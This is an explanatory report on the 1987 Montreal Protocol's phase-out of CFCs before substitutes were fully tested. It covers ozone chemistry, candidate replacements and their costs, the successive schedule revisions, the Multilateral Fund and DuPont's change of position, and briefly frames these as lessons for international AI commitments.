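# The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs before substitutes were ready, and what it implies for international AI commitments

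## CFCs, the ozone layer and what was available to replace them in 1987

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, sprays and electronics cleaning. Its signatories agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and by 1992 they had agreed to end it. For many uses, nobody yet sold a replacement that had passed its safety tests at a comparable price. Governments may face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI), where an international agreement could commit them to results that no one yet has the methods to deliver. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments made that kind of commitment and largely kept it.

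### What CFCs are and what they were for

A CFC is a compound containing only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists at General Motors developed the first one in the late 1920s as a coolant for refrigerators, when the alternatives were either poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they hardly react with anything and do not corrode metal. They also boil at low temperatures, so they can absorb heat by evaporating inside the refrigerator and release it by condensing outside. They were also cheap, and Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, credits this combination for their spread into many other industries.

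By the 1980s CFC-12 was the usual coolant in home refrigerators and car air conditioners. Foam makers used CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulation and cushions, and electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were still the propellants in deodorant sprays, except in the few countries that restricted them. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, cites industry estimates that 5,000 American businesses used CFCs to produce $28 billion worth of goods and services a year, and that installed equipment relying on them was worth more than $135 billion. That equipment mattered for any replacement because the owner of a working air conditioner wants a drop-in substitute, meaning a chemical that will run in the existing machine with little or no change.

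### How their chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 30 miles up, in a layer that would be only about three millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. The layer absorbs all of the sun's most energetic ultraviolet light and part of the next band, UV-B, which damages DNA and causes skin cancer. A thinner layer lets more UV-B through, which increases both kinds of harm.

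Sunlight makes ozone all the time by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which then join other oxygen molecules. Ozone also disappears all the time, when it meets a single oxygen atom and the two turn back into ordinary oxygen. The amount in the stratosphere is the balance between these processes. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote to support its CFC rules, sets out how CFCs tip the balance:

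1. CFC gas leaks from a machine, a foam or a spray can. Because it is so stable, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, and over the years it drifts up to the stratosphere.
2. There the harsh ultraviolet light that ozone keeps from the ground splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide then meets a single oxygen atom and gives the oxygen up: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

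The net result is O + O₃ → 2O₂. Each cycle destroys an ozone molecule and frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Bromine works the same way, which is why the treaty also covers halons, the bromine-containing gases in some fire extinguishers.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them reach the ozone layer and stay there. EPA put the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 at 64 years and that of CFC-12 at 108. John Hoffman of EPA worked out what this meant for policy in a paper for a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) workshop at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986. According to the summary in UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), 56 of every 100 kilograms of CFC-11 that escaped in 1987 would still be in the air in 2030, and just holding concentrations steady would take an 85 per cent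 cut in emissions. Waiting for better substitutes would therefore do damage that later cuts could not quickly undo.

Replacing the chlorine in a CFC with hydrogen makes it less harmful to the ozone layer. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 produces HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC). The hydrogen makes the molecule less stable, so most of it breaks down before reaching the stratosphere. Replacing both chlorine atoms produces HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which has no chlorine to release. Regulators compare such compounds by ozone depletion potential, the amount of ozone a kilogram destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. For HCFC-22, it is about 0.05.

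### From the first warning to the ozone hole

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, published the theory in 1974. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays, then the largest use. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and other firms followed. By the time US agencies banned CFCs from nearly all aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had already switched, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). CFC production for aerosols fell by 95 per cent.

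Replacing CFCs in aerosols was easy because substitutes already existed. Propane and butane were much cheaper than CFCs, and some products needed only a finger pump. At a UNEP workshop in Rome in May 1986, Hoffman presented a study that found a saving of $165 million from the switch to hydrocarbons. Other participants disputed this, according to UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), and one American pointed to serious accidents in filling plants and warehouses, since hydrocarbons are flammable. Dugoua finds no sign that the aerosol rules stimulated research on substitutes for CFCs in other uses.

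The issue then drew less attention. Much of the American public thought the aerosol ban had solved the problem, and a recession held down CFC sales. EPA floated a freeze on total US production in 1980 but dropped it, citing scientific uncertainty. The predictions of damage were also shrinking. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1982)307* (1982) records that a UNEP scientific committee's forecast of eventual ozone loss fell from 15 per cent in 1979 to about 10 per cent in 1980 and 5 to 10 per cent in 1981. Reports by the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the range to between 2 and 4 per cent. The fall was probably less reassuring than it looked. EPA later gathered a decade of results from one leading atmospheric model and found that they varied around a mean loss of 12.4 per cent and that none showed an increase in ozone. Meanwhile, US use of CFC-11 and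 CFC-12 had begun to grow again in 1982, and use of CFC-113 had never stopped growing.

Diplomacy continued through the lull, and in March 1985 thirty-four countries adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research, exchange information and adopt policies to prevent harm to the ozone layer, but it set no limit on any chemical. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex listing substances that might affect ozone.

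Two months later, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning sharply every spring. Japanese researchers had published a similar observation the year before without drawing attention to it, and archived satellite data later showed that the "ozone hole" had recurred since 1979. No model had predicted it, and scientists did not establish that CFCs were the cause until 1988, after the treaty. At Leesburg, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson advised delegates to leave the Antarctic finding out of their thinking about a CFC protocol until researchers had studied it for a year or two. It is hard to say how far they managed this. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think the hole broke the political stalemate while scientists were still arguing about it.

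### The five stages of a substitute

A rule is technology-forcing if it requires a result that existing commercial technology cannot yet deliver at acceptable cost. The aerosol ban was not such a rule, or only barely. Whether a limit on all CFC uses would be one depended on how far along the substitutes were, and "available" can mean several things. GAO reprints a chart from EPA and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, of the steps by which a new chemical reaches the market, and a DuPont manager gave much the same steps in UNEP's *Executive Summaries of the Presentations* (1988), from a meeting in The Hague. They come down to five stages:

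1. Chemists identify a compound with a suitable boiling point and the other properties the job needs.
2. Toxicologists test it. Tests of single and repeated exposure can be over within a year. Tests of lifetime exposure, which look for cancer and harm to reproduction, take several.
3. Engineers find a process that works at industrial scale, try it in a pilot plant and build a factory.
4. Equipment makers fit it to their products, which can mean new lubricants, different compressors or a loss of efficiency.
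5. The price comes down to what customers will pay, or the cheaper rival leaves the market.

The stages overlap, and a company in a hurry can build a plant before the last toxicity results are in, but it risks losing the whole investment if those results are bad.

### Where the candidates stood

Almost everything on the list had passed the first stage long before. Chemists had known many HCFCs and HFCs on paper and in the laboratory since the 1930s. A 1934 US patent, for example, covers refrigeration with CH₂ClF. (Dugoua's footnote lists it as HCFC-22, but the formula is that of HCFC-31.) But a known compound could still prove unusable. In January 1987 DuPont told Congress that it had dropped HCFC-31, HCFC-21 and HCFC-133a because early tests showed unacceptable toxicity.

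EPA commissioned two reviews of CFC alternatives before the treaty. The Radian Corporation, a contractor, reported that companies had stopped work on most of the alternatives because they performed worse than CFCs and cost more to make, and that toxicity data were incomplete, especially on long-term effects. An international committee of experts, which met in February and April 1987, favored HFC-134a to replace CFC-12 and HCFC-123 to replace CFC-11. It chose them largely because they were furthest along in testing, and it worried that the remaining tests might still rule out either one. In March 1987, however, EPA's own toxicologists found few or no data even on short-term exposure for six candidates, including these two. The accounts are not fully consistent, possibly because the companies held results they had not published.

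The table draws on GAO and on the Hague meeting of October 1988, so some entries flatter the position of a year earlier.

| Candidate | Possible use | Toxicity testing | Production | Difficulties in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | Some cooling, some foam, sprays | Some adverse results; one producer refused to sell it for personal sprays | On sale in quantity | Higher pressure than CFC-12; slight harm to ozone |
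| HFC-134a | In place of CFC-12 | Single-exposure tests complete; lifetime tests still to come | No commercial plant | No settled lubricant; some loss of efficiency |
| HCFC-123 | In place of CFC-11 | Single- and repeated-exposure tests complete; lifetime tests still to come | By-product of existing plants | Possibly too toxic for foam; poorer insulation |
| HCFC-141b | In place of CFC-11 in foam | Incomplete | No commercial plant | Flammable |
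| HCFC-142b and HFC-152a | Blends for cooling and sprays | Already in commercial use | On sale | Flammable |

HCFC-22 was the exception, because factories already made it and many air conditioners already used it. It could not simply replace CFC-12 in existing machines, because it works at higher pressure. In January 1988, more than a dozen producers pooled their toxicity testing of the two leading candidates, HFC-134a and HCFC-123, and the programme's chairman expected results in five to seven years.

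Some alternatives to CFCs were not fluorocarbons. Large food-processing plants already used ammonia for refrigeration. It cools very well but is toxic, so it needs trained staff and a separate room. EPA listed more than two dozen other industrial chemicals that could technically replace CFCs in at least one use. Several had drawbacks. Ethylene oxide, used for sterilising, causes cancer, and the solvent carbon tetrachloride itself depletes ozone. No one had identified a chemical substitute for halons.

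### What the substitutes would cost

Estimates of what substitutes would cost ranged from two to ten times the price of CFCs. Dugoua, citing the historian Edward Parson, reports that CFC manufacturers expected a multiple of two to five when they gave up their first research programmes on substitutes around 1981. At the Rome workshop in 1986, Halter of DuPont said that his company had spent heavily on alternatives other than HCFC-22 without success. Manufacture was the main obstacle, and even if DuPont solved it, he expected the substitutes to cost three to six times as much as existing CFCs. Mills, who spoke for the European chemical manufacturers, thought a multiple of eight to ten was more likely. Both men represented companies that sold CFCs and had reason to sound discouraging, although Radian's findings for EPA were also discouraging. In 1987 EPA's team of experts from five countries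 estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. CFCs then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, according to Andersen and colleagues, so EPA's estimate implies a price of roughly $4 to $9. Maxwell and Briscoe give a projection of five to ten times the cost of CFC-11 and CFC-12, but don't say who made it.

Some of these figures are production costs and others are selling prices, which may explain part of the spread. Even at the lowest figure, the substitutes would not have sold while CFCs remained on the market. Refrigerator makers could have absorbed even the highest, because the coolant was only a small part of the cost of a new machine. Richard Heckert, a DuPont executive, later wrote that the substitutes could never have competed at the start of the 1980s because they cost more. The chairman of the technical session in Rome observed that innovation in substitutes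 had closely followed the price of CFCs, and he expected more of it if that price rose.

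## The 1987 treaty and how its schedule was tightened

The delegates who met in Montreal in 1987 had to set limits on CFCs while the leading replacements were more expensive and only partly tested. They adopted the treaty on 16 September, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. Accounts of the treaty's limits differ, partly because governments later changed them. For example, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a consolidated text that includes every change up to 2018 and omits the original cuts. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the treaty as signed.

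### The limits of 1987

The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons. Developed countries accepted four limits on consumption, with 1986 as the baseline for each:

- From July 1989, they could consume no more CFCs than in 1986.
- From July 1993, they had to consume 20 per cent less.
- From July 1998, they had to consume 50 per cent less.
- From January 1992, they could consume no more halons than in 1986.

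Each limit applied to twelve-month periods, which is probably why some accounts put the 50 per cent cut in 1998 and others in 1999. Similar limits applied to production, but a country could produce an extra 10 per cent of its 1986 level, or 15 per cent once the last cut applied, mainly to supply developing countries.

The 1987 treaty set no date for eliminating CFCs. It mentioned elimination only in the preamble, as an "ultimate objective" that would depend on scientific developments and on technical and economic considerations.

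The 50 per cent cut was the only step that the parties (the countries bound by the treaty) could cancel. Cancelling it required a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and that majority had to account for two-thirds of all CFC consumption. Otherwise the cut went ahead, even if substitutes were not ready. Tightening the limits was slightly easier, because the two-thirds majority then had to represent only half of consumption.

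### How the treaty counts consumption

A country's consumption in a given year is its production plus its imports minus its exports. Officials multiply the figure for each chemical by its ozone depletion potential (ODP) and add up the results:

consumption = sum of ODP × (production + imports − exports)

The 1987 text gives CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 an ODP of 1.0, CFC-113 an ODP of 0.8 and CFC-115 an ODP of 0.6.

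Suppose a country consumes 100 tonnes of CFC-12, in refrigerators and sprays, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, in electronics cleaning. Its total is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 weighted tonnes. A 20 per cent cut removes 28 of these. The country can meet it by giving up 35 tonnes of CFC-113 (35 × 0.8 = 28), with no change for users of CFC-12. A 50 per cent cut removes 70. Giving up all the CFC-113 removes only 40, so the other 30 must come from CFC-12, but they can come from spray cans without affecting refrigerators.

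Because the treaty limited only each country's total CFC use, countries could begin with the uses that were cheapest to replace. That gave chemists and engineers several more years to finish the toxicity tests on HFC-134a and find a lubricant that worked with it. Each government could decide how to divide the cuts among users, whether through regulation, voluntary agreements or rising prices as supply shrank.

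The treaty limited halons separately from CFCs. It gives halon-1301 an ozone-depletion potential of 10, so under a combined limit, a country that cut one tonne of it could have kept using ten tonnes of CFC-12. Many fire services released halons in training and tests, and these releases were easy to cut. The separate limit stopped governments from using those cuts to delay reducing CFCs.

The formula also leaves out CFCs already inside machines. A car owner could keep an old air conditioner after new production stopped, and a mechanic could refill it with CFC-12 recovered from a scrapped car. The later bans, which limited consumption to zero, therefore did not require anyone to throw away working equipment, and old CFCs could go on leaking for years.

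### Countries outside the treaty and developing countries

A limit that covered only some countries might have moved CFC production to the others, so the treaty restricted trade with non-parties in stages. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties by January 1990. By 1992 they were to list products containing the chemicals, and then ban imports of those products too. By 1994 they were to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards.

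Developed countries could still export CFCs to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports from their consumption. If the country in the example had exported 10 weighted tonnes to a non-party, its calculated consumption would have been 150 instead of 140. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies for those exports. Technology for recycling or for making substitutes was exempt. Parties could also import from a non-party that showed it met the limits.

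These rules put the most pressure on countries that exported refrigerators or electronics, and less on countries with their own CFC factories and a large home market. China, India and 16 of the other countries present were still outside the treaty when UNEP held talks in Nairobi in August 1989.

Developing countries that joined got more time. They could put off each limit by ten years as long as they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. About 4 billion people lived in developing countries, so the allowance came to some 1.2 million tonnes a year. The treaty's scientific advisers told delegates in Nairobi that emissions at that level would exceed those of the whole world at the time. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on the talks, some developing countries replied that the scenario was extremely unrealistic, and one said it had no intention of producing that much.

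The delay also had a technical advantage, because by the time the limits applied to poorer countries, substitutes would have been on sale elsewhere for years and would probably have become cheaper. In the 1987 text, the parties also promised to help these countries get alternatives and the money to use them, but they set up no fund for the purpose.

### Reviews, adjustments and amendments

The parties had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Before each review they had to convene panels of experts and give them up to a year to report. The parties started early. In October 1988, before the treaty had taken effect, a working group in The Hague set up four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics.

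After a review, the parties could change the treaty in two ways. The first, an adjustment, tightens the limits on chemicals already on the list. The parties must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a qualified majority can decide, and the result binds every party. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice, without ratification. The 1987 text allowed no reservations, so a country that lost the vote had to comply or leave.

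An amendment adds new chemicals or duties, and it takes longer because it binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted the London Amendment in June 1990, but it did not take effect until 10 August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by July 1993, according to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*.

So governments could shorten the CFC schedule quickly if the substitutes turned out well. They could not control a harmful substitute as quickly unless it was already on the list, which did not include HCFCs in 1987.

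### The technology panel of 1989

The technology panel brought together 110 experts from 22 countries. One of its chairmen, Stephen Andersen, later led the 2018 history of the substitutes. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) presented the panel's conclusions in July. The panel judged that countries could cut their use of the five CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000. The rest would go to machines still in service, especially car air conditioners, and to minor uses such as inhaled medicines. The panel expected these remaining uses to end in another five to ten years.

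The prospects varied by use:

| Use | What the panel thought feasible | Need for new HCFCs or HFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling (25% of world CFC use) | New designs already possible for many products; up to 15–20 years to replace existing machines | High |
| Foam (25%) | A 60–70% cut by 1993 and almost all by 1995 | High |
| Cleaning with CFC-113 (16%) | All by 2000 | Partial |
| Aerosols | Almost all at once, except some medical products | Low |
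| Sterilising | All by 1995 in developed countries | Low |

The forecast depended on the assumption that the HCFCs and HFCs then in testing would prove environmentally acceptable and reach the market. Several companies had begun to build plants on the strength of early toxicity results, but the final results were two or more years away. When delegates in Nairobi revised the summary five weeks later, they changed the wait for final results to "three or more years" and the range of 95 to 98 per cent to "at least 95 per cent".

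The panel expected the new chemicals to take only part of the market. Industry projected that in 2000 HCFCs would take up to 30 per cent of it and HFCs another 10 per cent. Other products and processes, such as cleaning with water or not cleaning at all, would account for the remaining 60 per cent. The summary also concluded that existing methods could achieve a cut of much more than 50 per cent "even with no new substitute chemicals".

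If that is right, the 1987 treaty was less risky than it looked, because countries could have met its whole schedule even if HFC-134a and HCFC-123 had both failed their tests. The negotiators did not have this assessment, though, and some of the methods had improved since they met. According to UNEP's summary, concern about ozone encouraged new cleaning agents that worked as well as CFC-113 or better. Governments took the larger technological risk later, when they decided to move from halving CFCs to eliminating them.

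The panel considered a replacement technically feasible if it did not substantially reduce the product's performance or reliability, and left the question of price to the economists. The economic panel expected the first 50 per cent cut to need modest investment and have little or no net cost. Cost estimates for the remaining cuts, mainly in cooling, rigid foam, solvents and fire protection, varied widely. The new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. A phase-out in much less than ten years would cost substantially more than a slower one, because companies would have to scrap equipment early.

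Some delegations in Nairobi rejected the economic findings as unclear and not objective. They argued that substitutes were technically possible but not economical, since CFCs were so much cheaper, and that companies would make them only if governments discouraged or banned CFCs. They objected that this would unfairly burden developing countries, which had done little to cause the problem. But their claim that companies would make substitutes only if governments acted is also a good argument for a binding limit, and it is close to what DuPont's Heckert later wrote about the early 1980s.

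The panel was least sure about halons, and its members could not agree on a timetable. Most thought conservation and other kinds of fire protection would allow a complete phase-out by 2005. Some thought a 60 per cent cut within five years was the most anyone could achieve, and others considered any schedule premature until substitutes existed.

### London, 1990

The case for going further came mainly from scientific findings. By 1989 researchers had traced the Antarctic ozone hole mainly to industrial chlorine and bromine. They had also found that winter ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 3 to 5.5 per cent since 1969, more than natural causes could explain.

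The 1987 limits would not have solved the problem even if every country had obeyed them. The air then held about 3 parts of chlorine per billion, and the ozone hole had appeared when it held 1.5 to 2. UNEP's draft compared several policies by the level each would produce in 2050:

| Policy | Chlorine in 2050, parts per billion |
|---|---|
| The 1987 treaty | about 8 |
| No CFCs, with HCFCs replacing half of them | about 6 |
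| The same, with methyl chloroform frozen at 1986 levels | about 4.5 |
| The same, with no methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride | about 3.5 |

The 1987 treaty did not cover the chlorinated solvents methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, so ending CFCs alone would still have let chlorine double. The scientists also estimated that each further year of CFC emissions at the current rate would delay chlorine's fall below 2 parts per billion by about five years.

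In May 1989, governments meeting in Helsinki declared their support for ending CFCs no later than 2000. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, proposed a slightly slower schedule in Nairobi that August. Production would stop by 2000, but consumption would fall by 95 per cent by then and end in 2005. His proposal was close to what the technology panel thought feasible.

Delegates also discussed the effect of setting a deadline for phasing out halons before anyone knew how to meet it. A number of delegations wanted a target date so that industry could plan the phase-out and look for alternatives. One delegation opposed exemptions for essential uses because they might stifle the research needed to replace halons in those uses. Another worried about agreeing to a total ban before anyone had found a substitute that worked in nuclear power plants and submarines.

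In London in June 1990 the parties went beyond Tolba's proposal. They agreed to cut CFCs by 50 per cent from 1995 and by 85 per cent from 1997, and to end them from 2000. They also agreed to halve halons from 1995 and end them from 2000, except for essential uses. The London text that the Marine Mammal Commission reprints replaces the paragraph containing the 20 per cent cut of 1993 and has no equivalent step, so the new schedule was looser than the old one for eighteen months from July 1993.

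All this was an adjustment and bound every party. The London Amendment added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs.

The final toxicity results were still at least a year away, and probably more than two. The panel had found a way to remove about 95 per cent of CFC use by 2000, but the parties had promised to remove all of it. Recycled CFCs could cover part of this gap, because most of the last 5 per cent was for servicing old machines. The panel had assumed that in 2000 people would recover and reuse 60 per cent of the CFCs in existing cooling equipment. A bad toxicity result for HFC-134a or the main HCFCs would have been much harder to deal with, because the parties would have had to find another replacement for a large part of the cooling and foam markets or vote to relax the schedule.

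### The Multilateral Fund

The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to switch. Several of them had said at the Nairobi talks that they could meet their obligations only with technical and financial help, and had called for a trust fund. One delegation also asked that its industries be able to go straight to lasting replacements, without adopting intermediate ones that they would soon have to replace.

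The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing something without CFCs. For a refrigerator factory, that can include new equipment and training, but not an expansion the owner wanted anyway. Developed countries pay into the fund, and a committee of seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones approves the spending. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

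The amendment gave developing countries two further safeguards. It acknowledged that their ability to comply would depend on whether the money and technology arrived. It also changed the voting rule for adjustments, which now require separate majorities of developing and developed countries. In November 2026, the parties agreed to add $695 million to the fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

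### Copenhagen, 1992

In June 1991 the parties asked the merged technology and economic panel whether an earlier phase-out was possible, for example by 1997. The reply is in UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991), which summarises the work of all the panels. It reported that world CFC consumption was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level, although the only limit in force was the freeze. Developed countries were on course to reach the 50 per cent cut in 1992, three years before the London deadline, and substitutes had advanced faster than the 1989 panel had predicted.

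Most of the reduction in CFC use came from simple changes. Makers of aerosols and flexible foam had switched to hydrocarbons, and electronics firms had switched to water-based cleaning, alcohol or processes that needed no cleaning. Refrigeration companies were recovering and recycling their CFCs and using more HCFCs and ammonia, and insulation makers had reduced the amount of CFC in their foam.

This was encouraging, but most of it was in the half that economists had expected to cost little or nothing. It was weaker evidence about car air conditioners, refrigerators and rigid foam, where much of the phase-out still depended on the new chemicals.

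Meanwhile, researchers had found significant ozone losses at middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time outdoors, as well as in winter. They expected losses in the 1990s to match those of the 1980s even if every country followed the London schedule.

In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties agreed to cut CFCs by 75 per cent from 1994 and to end them from 1996. Halons would end from 1994. Both bans allowed for essential uses, and developed countries could still make some CFCs for developing ones, which had until 2010 to stop using them. An amendment brought HCFCs under control. The table shows how the ceiling on CFC consumption in developed countries changed, as a percentage of the 1986 level:

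| From | Montreal (1987) | London (1990) | Copenhagen (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| July 1993 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| January 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| January 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| January 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| January 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| July 1998 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| January 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The new deadline left industry just over three years, although companies had been preparing for some kind of phase-out since London. The toxicity tests may not have been complete even then. The Nairobi revision had put the final results in late 1992 at the earliest, and the chairman of the industry's testing programme had expected them between 1993 and 1995. But the parties knew far more than they had in 1987 or 1990. They had two panel reports, several years of falling consumption and a list of methods already in use in factories. At each meeting they promised more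 than anyone had yet shown to be possible, but by 1992 the uncertainty had narrowed mostly to cooling and insulation.

### Production cuts and the recovery of ozone

The parties have now ended more than 99 per cent of the production and consumption of controlled chemicals, according to Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine that cites the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). That figure excludes chemicals that factories use up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because the current treaty text does not count them. Some of this feedstock escapes. According to new research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), growing feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay the recovery of the ozone layer by up to a decade.

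The ozone layer is recovering slowly, as the long lifetimes of CFCs would lead one to expect. WMO and UNEP sponsor a scientific assessment every four years, and the 2022 edition is the latest to have appeared in full. Its authors expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if policies stay as they are. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. The next full edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. (NOAA is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which contributes to the assessments.)

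The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

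## DuPont's move from opposition to support, 1974-1988

When the parties promised in 1990 to end CFCs, they were relying on a few chemical companies to finish developing the substitutes. The largest was DuPont, which sold CFCs under the brand name Freon and had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. For twelve years it argued against further limits on CFCs, but in September 1986 it came out in favour of a worldwide limit, and in March 1988 it said it would stop making them altogether. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so leaving the business would not endanger the company, but that doesn't explain the timing of its change in position.

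### The pledge of 1975

DuPont took an interest in what happened to CFCs in the air before anyone connected them with ozone. In 1972 it invited other manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons, and pointed out that nearly a billion pounds of them were released each year. Nineteen companies then formed a research panel, which eventually funded at least $20 million of work at universities and government laboratories, according to Andersen and colleagues.

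After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, DuPont argued that there was time to test it because it predicted slow ozone loss. The company asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for more research. It also promised to stop making the suspect compounds "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", and repeated the promise in a newspaper advertisement in June 1975. DuPont did not specify how much ozone loss would count as a threat, set a date for a review or appoint an outside judge, so it could decide for itself when the condition had been met.

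Meanwhile the company fought the proposed limits on aerosols. A spokesman said that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. *Du Pont*, an undated case study by critics of the company, quotes DuPont's chairman in July 1975 calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". The chairman at the time was Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who, in Maxwell and Briscoe's account, preferred working with governments to fighting them. The two accounts are compatible, because DuPont helped Congress draft a general law on toxic chemicals in 1976 while it resisted rules aimed at its own products. Others in the industry were cruder, and one aerosol trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

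DuPont lost the argument over aerosols, and the American ban put as much as a quarter of its CFC business at risk. American factories had too much capacity, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans because their governments had rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market. People at DuPont concluded that public alarm had produced a ban that the evidence did not justify. They had also seen how a rule in one country could help competitors in another.

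### Substitutes research and the Alliance

DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. That was many times the $3 million to $5 million that DuPont and other companies had first put into testing the ozone theory. In 1980 DuPont published its conclusion that several compounds, including HCFC-22, were environmentally acceptable and had the right physical properties for some, but not all, existing uses of CFCs.

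In the same year EPA proposed extending its rules beyond aerosols. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of CFC producers and their customers. Including the customers made political sense because there were only a handful of producers, but thousands of businesses used CFCs, and a congressman was likely to have some in his district. EPA dropped its proposal, and around 1981 DuPont stopped funding its substitutes programme.

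DuPont and its critics explain that decision differently. DuPont said it was based on the market, since nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs remained on sale. *Du Pont* attributes it to politics, because once Ronald Reagan took office, the company knew that no rule was coming. The two explanations overlap, because only a rule could have created the market. The main disagreement is over how far DuPont was responsible for the absence of a rule. The Alliance lobbied against one, but Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that this made much difference. By then the public had lost interest, forecasts of ozone loss were falling, and the new administration disliked regulation.

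Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman from 1987 to 1989, later said in an oral history interview that while the company waited for the science, it had been working on alternatives "all during that period" (Heckert and Bohning, *Richard E. Heckert*, 1994). This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Maxwell and Briscoe also report that DuPont withdrew the programme's money in the early 1980s, and Falkner writes that the company decided in 1986 to "revive" it. Some laboratory work may have continued in between, or Heckert, speaking thirteen years later, may have conflated two separate programmes.

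The gap mattered because of the toxicity tests, which producers started in 1988 and which took five to seven years. If DuPont had started them in 1981, it would have had the results between 1986 and 1988, about when governments were negotiating and signing the treaty. This is probably the best argument that the company's decision caused a delay. It holds even if DuPont was right that it could not have sold the chemicals, because the tests required no factory or customers.

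### The statement of September 1986

By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. In June 1986, DuPont scientists Joe Steed and Mack McFarland began to work out what continued growth would do to the ozone layer. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 WMO report, and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

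DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position and then published a statement, signed by Joseph Glas, the head of the Freon division. DuPont still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, and that measurements over 20 years showed no lasting change in the world's total ozone. Its concern was growth. All the models predicted significant depletion if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level and stayed high, and nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. (At 3 per cent a year, emissions triple in about 37 years. At 5 per cent, they triple in about 23.)

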